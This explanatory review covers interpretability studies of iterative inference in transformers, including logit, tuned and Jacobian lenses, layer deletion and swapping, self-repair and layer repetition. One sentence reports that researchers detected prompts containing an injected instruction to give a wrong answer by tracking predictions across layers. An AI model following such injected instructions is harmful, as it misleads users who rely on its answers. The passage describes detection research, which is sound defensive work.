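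In models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens gave predictions with much lower perplexity and less bias than the logit lens. Perplexity also fell steadily with depth. Belrose and colleagues present this as iterative inference, citing Jastrzębski et al. (2018) for that view in their introduction. In an appendix, they repeat the 2018 paper's measurement of gradient alignment, this time on a language model.

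A trained probe can use information that the model itself doesn't use, so Belrose et al. (2023) also ran a causal test of the tuned lens. For a given layer, they searched for the direction in the hidden state whose removal changed the lens's output most, then for the next most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. They removed a direction by setting the hidden state's component along it to its average value. They then removed the same directions from the hidden states of the running model and measured how much its final output changed. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, ranking the directions by their effect on the lens gave a similar order to ranking them by their effect on the model (Spearman correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean identical order), and no direction had a large effect on the lens but little effect on the model.

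In a second check, Belrose and colleagues replaced the values along the ten most influential directions with those from another text. The lens's output and the model's output tended to shift the same way, more so at later layers, and the agreement was somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

If layers refine a prediction, harder examples might need more layers. For each example, Belrose and colleagues recorded the layer after which Pythia 12B's top guess stopped changing, and the training step after which the model's answer stopped changing. On all 11 tasks for which they report results, the top guess tended to settle at later layers on examples that took longer to learn, with correlations between 0.16 and 0.66. They also used the trajectory of predictions across layers to detect whether a prompt contained an injected instruction to give a wrong answer. This worked almost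 perfectly on five of nine tasks, although a simpler test on a single middle layer did about as well on most tasks.

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, trained tuned lenses for Mamba and RWKV, two recurrent language models that have residual blocks but no standard attention. Perplexity again fell with each layer. In Mamba's earliest layers, the lenses returned the input token, which Paulo and colleagues attribute to the model using the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. That can't be the full explanation, because GPT-2 also shares its matrix, yet the input token disappears from its lens predictions after one layer.

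### Whether the layers share one prediction

Falling perplexity is weaker evidence of refinement than it appears. A 2023 objection on LessWrong was that separately trained probes should improve with depth in any working network. For example, an image classifier might find lines first, then curves, then eyes, then faces. Predicting the label is easier from faces than from lines, so a probe on a later layer will do better, even though the early layers contain no prediction for the later ones to refine. On this view, convincing evidence would require a single lens that works at every layer, because only then would successive layers be updating the same representation of the prediction.

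Belrose and colleagues applied the translator trained for one layer of Pythia 12B to the hidden states of every other layer, and measured how much the loss rose above its value on the translator's own layer. These transfer penalties were low overall and lowest between neighbouring layers. They grew as the layers' statistics became less similar (the correlation between penalty and similarity was −0.78), which mostly means as the layers got further apart. Moving a translator from a layer with the high-variance dimensions to one without them raised the loss more than the reverse.

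This answers the objection only in part. Neighbouring layers do share a format, as iterative inference requires, but the format changes across the network. We would also expect low penalties between neighbours from small updates of any kind. If a block barely changes the hidden state, the previous layer's translator will still work on the result, whether the block improved the prediction or did something unrelated.

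The logit lens meets the demand more directly. It is the same for every layer, with no training to adapt it to each one, and its predictions for GPT-2 improve gradually. The 2018 experiment also used a single classifier for all layers, and its predictions improved gradually too. The objection is therefore weak for these networks, but it still largely applies to GPT-Neo and BLOOM, where the logit lens fails.

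### From next-token guesses to intermediate concepts

Recent work uses both lenses as standard tools but also shows how much a next-token readout misses. Oskin, who cites the 2018 paper as an older source of the refinement view, trained transformers whose units act as simple detectors and used a tuned lens to see what each unit adds to the residual stream. The tuned lens showed the computation behind a completion several layers earlier than the logit lens did. Still, only about half of the feed-forward detectors added something that matched a recognisable category of words, and those for abstract concepts tended not to.

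In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked three vision-language models whether an image contained a certain object, and tracked the tuned-lens scores for "yes" and "no" through the layers. Simple classifiers given only these scores could recover many details of the image that the models had not been asked about, such as the object's material. The full hidden states revealed nearly everything about the scene, including the objects in the background, so they contain far more than the current prediction of the next token.

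A newer method drops the aim of predicting the next token. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, ask how a small change to $h_i$ would affect what the model says, either immediately or later in the text. The Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the final hidden state with respect to $h_i$, gives the answer to first order. At a single token position, it is the bracketed factor in He and colleagues' gradient formula: an identity matrix $I$ from the skip connections, plus a term for what the later layers do with $h_i$. The logit lens keeps only $I$; as *U-Space* (2026) puts it, the lens implicitly treats all the later layers as the identity. Gurnee and colleagues keep both terms. They average the Jacobian over 1,000 prompts and over its effects on the current and all later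 positions, and call the result $J_i$. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is then

$$\text{JLens}(h_i) = \text{LogitLens}(J_i h_i)$$

It has the same form as a tuned lens without the constant, and it also corrects for drift between layers. But $J_i$ is computed from the model's derivatives rather than trained to match the final output.

The difference shows up on questions that require an intermediate step. On one prompt, the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then the answer "red" at successive depths of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The logit lens found "Mars" and "red" only in the upper layers. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way up, because it had learned to infer the likely answer from early clues. On six sets of such prompts, the J-lens recovered the known intermediate concept most reliably and the tuned lens least. On multi-step questions, removing the J-lens's direction for that concept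 changed the output about twice as much as removing either other lens's direction. However, the J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, and the tuned lens was the best.

These results make the tuned lens's smooth trajectories weaker evidence of iterative inference. The early-exit loss could fall steadily as the hidden states go from "color" through "Mars" to "red", even though these states are not successively better guesses at "red". Gurnee and colleagues also found that in the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens's matrix was practically the identity, so its advantage over the logit lens there came almost entirely from the constant $b_i$, which is the same for every input. Presumably the constant shifts the guesses towards common words, which lowers perplexity without showing that the model has formed any prediction yet.

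The J-lens also has limits. Gurnee and colleagues define J-space as the set of hidden states that can be built by adding together a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25. The part of a hidden state that lies in this space accounts for at most 10% of the variance, so most of what the model represents is outside it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, notes that the lens is most informative between about 38% and 92% of Sonnet 4.5's depth. The lens can name only concepts that are single tokens, so "blackmail" appears as "black". Gurnee and colleagues built a variant for longer words from the average hidden state just before each word appears, but it sometimes skips ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does.

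In the first third of the network, the J-lens is as noisy as the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether the early layers lack content that the model could express in words, or contain it in a form that an average over so many later layers cannot capture.

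## Tests of iterative inference in language models

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* reports the most direct test of iterative inference in language models. It repeats the 2018 gradient measurement on Pythia 6.9B, a model with 32 layers.

### The gradient test on Pythia

Belrose and colleagues computed the gradient alignment of every layer's update in Pythia 6.9B on about 16 million tokens of text. The model's hidden state has 4,096 numbers for each token, and they treated each sequence of 2,048 tokens as a single vector with 8,388,608 components. At every layer, the alignment was negative at least 95% of the time, and its absolute value never exceeded 0.05.

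For comparison, they drew 250 random vectors with the same number of components and computed the cosine between every pair. Only 5% of these cosines were below −0.0006, while almost all of the model's were.

The effect is far above chance but accounts for very little of each update, as in the last block of ResNet-110. A cosine of −0.05 is roughly 145 times the typical magnitude for two random vectors with this many components, but 99.75% of the update's squared length is still perpendicular to the gradient.

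This remainder may still be useful. No layer could follow the gradient closely anyway, because the gradient depends on the actual next token, which isn't available to the model. The early-exit loss also measures only what the unembedding can use immediately. If a layer stores information that a later layer will need, that part of its update may not affect the early-exit loss.

The test has two weaknesses. Each cosine pools 2,048 tokens, so a layer could raise the loss on many of them and still get a negative value for the sequence. Part of the alignment may also be unrelated to the input. For example, a layer that added the same vector to every hidden state, shifting the predictions towards common words, would lower the early-exit loss on almost any text. Subtracting each layer's average update before taking the cosine would control for this, which the comparison with random vectors does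 not.

### Deleting and swapping layers

Belrose and colleagues also deleted each of Pythia's layers in turn, as Veit's group had done with ResNets. The first layer was crucial, but deleting any other layer barely raised perplexity. One would expect this if each layer makes one small correction among many, but also if some layers do very little.

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models, none larger than 6.9 billion parameters. Without retraining, the altered models kept 72–95% of their original top predictions. Deleting or moving the first layer was catastrophic in every model, so that range evidently excludes it. Swapping the last two layers was also catastrophic in some models.

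Swapping two neighbouring layers in the middle of the network did less harm than deleting one. Neighbouring middle layers therefore seem to work largely independently of each other's output, since a layer that relied heavily on the one before it should work less well when run first.

Lad and colleagues combined these results with measurements on Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models to propose four stages of inference:

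1. **Detokenization.** Early layers join the pieces of a word or name. Attention here goes mostly to nearby tokens, and one head in Pythia 2.8B specialises in connecting the last piece of a long word to the first.
2. **Feature engineering.** Layers up to about the middle work out what the text means. Simple classifiers trained on the hidden states became better at detecting whether "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences, while the logit lens still showed very uncertain predictions.
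3. **Prediction ensembling.** From around the midpoint, many neurons that each raise the scores of particular tokens act together, and the logit lens's predictions become steadily more certain.
4. **Residual calibration.** Near the end, neurons that lower the scores of particular tokens become more common and remove unlikely candidates. Earlier versions called this stage "residual sharpening"; the new name comes from the version published at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*.

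Only the last two stages are clearly refinement in the 2018 sense, because they work directly on the prediction. Feature engineering is closer to the view of Greff and colleagues, in which layers improve features whether or not the prediction improves right away. Detokenization looks more like representation learning. Even calibration can raise the loss, if the model becomes more certain of a wrong answer.

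The stages describe average behavior, and the boundaries between them are blurred. Lad and colleagues note that several stages may occur in the same layer and that individual tokens may take different routes.

### A change halfway through Llama 3.1 70B

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found a sharper division in a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B. The relative update size stayed fairly steady in the first half of the network, dropped abruptly near the middle, especially for attention layers, and rose again only in the last few layers.

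They next skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the updates of all later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on later updates, but it changed the model's output about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. When they skipped a second-half layer only at earlier tokens, the computation at later tokens barely changed, except when the layer was one of a few at the very top. So the late layers help predict the next token but contribute almost nothing that later positions use.

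The logit lens began to converge on the model's final prediction at about the same depth. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the network mostly refines the output distribution. This is the best evidence so far for a distinct refinement phase in a language model, though each test used only ten prompts, all school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. The paper also reports its main results for other Llama and Qwen models.

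As in ResNets, late updates may be small relative to the hidden state only because the hidden state grows with depth. If all updates had the same length and unrelated directions, an update's relative size would be about 0.22 after 20 layers, 0.16 after 40 and 0.11 after 80. Training can offset this by making the later layers' weights larger, but weight decay discourages large weights.

Steady growth, however, would produce a smooth decline rather than a sudden drop. It could explain part of the skipping result, because each layer normalises its input, and removing a relatively small update would hardly change that input. It is a weaker explanation for why the logit lens starts to converge at the same depth.

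Csordás and colleagues also report the cosine similarity between each update and the hidden state it is added to, which is easy to confuse with gradient alignment. They interpret a negative value as erasing existing features and a positive value as strengthening them. In Llama 3.1 70B, after a few early layers, the cosine was mostly negative in the first half of the network and positive in the second.

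This cosine cannot tell us whether an update lowers the early-exit loss. Llama's final normalisation removes the overall length of the hidden state, so multiplying $h$ by any positive number $c$ leaves the prediction unchanged:

$$\mathcal{L}(c\,h) = \mathcal{L}(h)$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to $c$, and then setting $c = 1$, gives

$$h \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(h)}{\partial h} = 0$$

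The gradient is therefore perpendicular to the hidden state. An update that only scaled up the hidden state would have a cosine of 1 with it and a gradient alignment of zero.

### Do harder problems use more layers?

An iterative method might be expected to take more steps on harder problems. To test this, Csordás and colleagues calculated a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's importance $e_l$:

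$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\,e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

Here $e_l$ measures how much skipping layer $l$ changes later layers' updates at future tokens. The score did not rise with the difficulty of mathematics problems or with the number of facts the model had to combine to answer a question. The tests used 20 examples at each level.

Belrose and colleagues had found that Pythia 12B's top guess tends to settle later on harder examples. This is compatible with the Llama result, since a guess may take longer to settle even if the layers influence one another in the same way. The Llama result is harder to reconcile with the J-lens study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which intermediate concepts appeared one after another at increasing depths. However, the models and methods differ, and a score averaged over whole layers could miss a short chain of steps that involves only a small part of each layer.

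Csordás and colleagues also trained linear maps to predict the hidden states of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth. The larger model therefore seems to spread similar work over more and smaller steps. If it used its extra layers for new kinds of computation, some of its layers should have had no good match in the smaller model. He and colleagues had found a similar pattern in ResNets, where blocks in deeper networks change their input less.

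### Layers that undo each other's work

Layers can make small updates that do not all point in the same direction. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026; first presented in 2025) compared the updates of different layers on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), each layer tended to reverse part of the previous layer's update, mostly in the first two-thirds of the network. The average cosine between neighbouring updates was about −0.2. Updates from layers further apart were mostly unrelated or pointed in similar directions.

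The reversal is learned, since in OLMo 7B it was absent 5% of the way through training and had begun to appear by 21%. It is also a response to what the previous layer wrote. When Patrawala and colleagues scaled up one layer's update in Llama 3.1 8B, the next layer opposed it more strongly. Among the directions in which a layer had written most strongly, the next layer cancelled some almost completely but amplified others by about half.

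They suggest that a layer adds several candidate features and the next layer removes those that don't fit the context. In "1,808,202", for example, a layer processing "202" might add features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next layer might remove the first two. They did not test this explanation directly.

Layers that undo each other's updates can be consistent with iterative inference, because an iterative method that overshoots behaves in the same way. For example, the loss $h^2/2$ has gradient $h$. Starting from $h = 1$, an update of −1.5 moves $h$ to −0.5, and an update of +0.75 then moves it to 0.25. The two updates point in opposite directions, but each goes against the gradient, and the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.125 to about 0.03. The cosine between neighbouring updates therefore doesn't determine whether either of them lowers the loss.

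It does count against a simpler view that each layer adds a lasting piece of the answer, because a feature found at one layer may be gone after the next.

Two of the seven families, Phi and GPT-2, did not show the reversal, and nostalgebraist's original evidence for gradual convergence came from GPT-2. Pythia was not among the seven, so these studies don't measure both gradient alignment and the reversal in the same model.

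Patrawala and colleagues also checked more carefully whether their results could be due to chance. Even a cosine of −0.1 is about six standard deviations from zero when the baseline is random vectors in 4,096 dimensions. But unrelated outputs from the same two layers tend to point in some of the same directions, and against that baseline a typical reversal was only about three standard deviations out. For the same reason, the random vectors in the Pythia gradient test were probably too weak a baseline.

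### Self-repair

Deletion experiments can understate what a layer does if later layers make up for its absence. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this compensation for single attention heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models. A head's direct effect is the amount its output adds to the score of the correct next token, ignoring any use that later components make of it. Rushing and Nanda replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text and compared two changes:

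$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{score} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head's direct effect falls from 0.5 to zero but the score falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was partial and very uneven. Even for a single head, it could be almost absent on one token and exceed the head's original effect on another.

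Some of the repair did not come from later layers improving a guess. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream vector, and the final normalisation then scales up everything that remains. This accounted for perhaps 30% of the repair. Another part came from neurons that normally subtract from an earlier component's contribution. If a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3.

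Rushing and Nanda nevertheless think iterative inference may explain part of the phenomenon. If each layer corrects some of the error remaining in its input, later layers could also correct the error left by a missing head. Their best example involves heads that complete sentences by copying a name from earlier in the text. When researchers disable these heads, certain "backup" heads in later layers take over. The backup heads also started copying names when they received the residual stream that the usual heads normally read, which suggests that both groups respond to the same signal.

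### Circuits and refinement

Other computations depend on a fixed order. The standard example is the induction head, which continues repeated patterns. Suppose "Ada Lovelace" appears early in a text and "Ada" appears again later. A head in one layer records at the position of "Lovelace" that "Ada" came before it. A head in a later layer needs this record to find "Lovelace" and raise its score, so it must run after the first.

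Interpretability researchers call such a chain of specialised components a circuit. Rushing and Nanda count circuits as evidence against iterative inference and report anecdotally that induction heads don't seem to be self-repaired. Csordás and colleagues also found a few pairs of layers in Llama 3.1 70B, sometimes far apart, in which the later layer depended strongly on the earlier one.

How much this conflicts with iterative inference depends on how strong a version of the claim is meant. The 2018 claim concerns the sign of a layer's total effect on the loss. A layer contains many heads and thousands of neurons, and some can improve the current prediction while others prepare information for later. The mark on "Lovelace" may not lower the early-exit loss when the first head writes it, but the head that uses the mark then lowers the loss in the ordinary way. More than 99% of each update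 in Pythia is available for this kind of preparation.

Circuits do rule out the stronger claim that all layers do the same job and could run in any order. The deletion results don't support that claim, because they are averages over ordinary text, and a layer that is essential for one rare kind of sentence would still look dispensable.

### Repeating layers

Running a layer several times is a more demanding test of whether layers do the same job. Lad and colleagues took blocks of five layers and ran each layer twice, an experiment similar to the one Jastrzębski and colleagues ran with the last block of a ResNet. Repeating layers in the second half of a model made its predictions more certain, and repeats at 80–90% of the depth improved benchmark scores. But *Is One Layer Enough?* cites earlier work in which repeating a single layer severely damaged language models, so the benefit seems to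 depend on which layers are repeated and how often.

*Is One Layer Enough?* studies transformers that make predictions from tables of data rather than text. Rezaei Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger tested six of these models (three versions of TabPFN, two of LimiX, and TabICL) on 49 classification tasks. Skipping a middle or late layer usually did little harm, and the layers after the gap often restored the accuracy of the intermediate predictions. Repeating certain layers slightly improved LimiX-16M and the first TabPFN. Swapping layers did more harm than it does in language models, which fits poorly with the idea that the layers are interchangeable.

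Rezaei Balef and colleagues then trained three small models from scratch. One had six different layers, one had a single layer applied once, and one had a single layer applied up to six times. The model that applied its layer once did clearly worse than the other two. The model that repeated its layer performed almost identically to the six-layer model while using only 20% as many parameters.

This shows that iterative refinement is sufficient for these tasks at a small scale. It doesn't show that a model with six separate layers learns to do this, since the repeated layer was trained for repetition from the start. The result is still stronger than the 2018 result for ResNets, where sharing weights among blocks clearly reduced accuracy. All three models also perform well below the best tabular models.

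Reusing layers had less consistent benefits when Csordás and colleagues trained models with 244 million parameters on mathematics problems. They compared a standard transformer with MoEUT, a transformer that reuses its layers, on multiplication and division problems longer than those in training. When the models were trained to predict the question as well as the answer, as ordinary language models are, MoEUT scored 36% and the standard model 41%. When they were trained to predict only the answer, MoEUT scored 63% and the standard model 48%.
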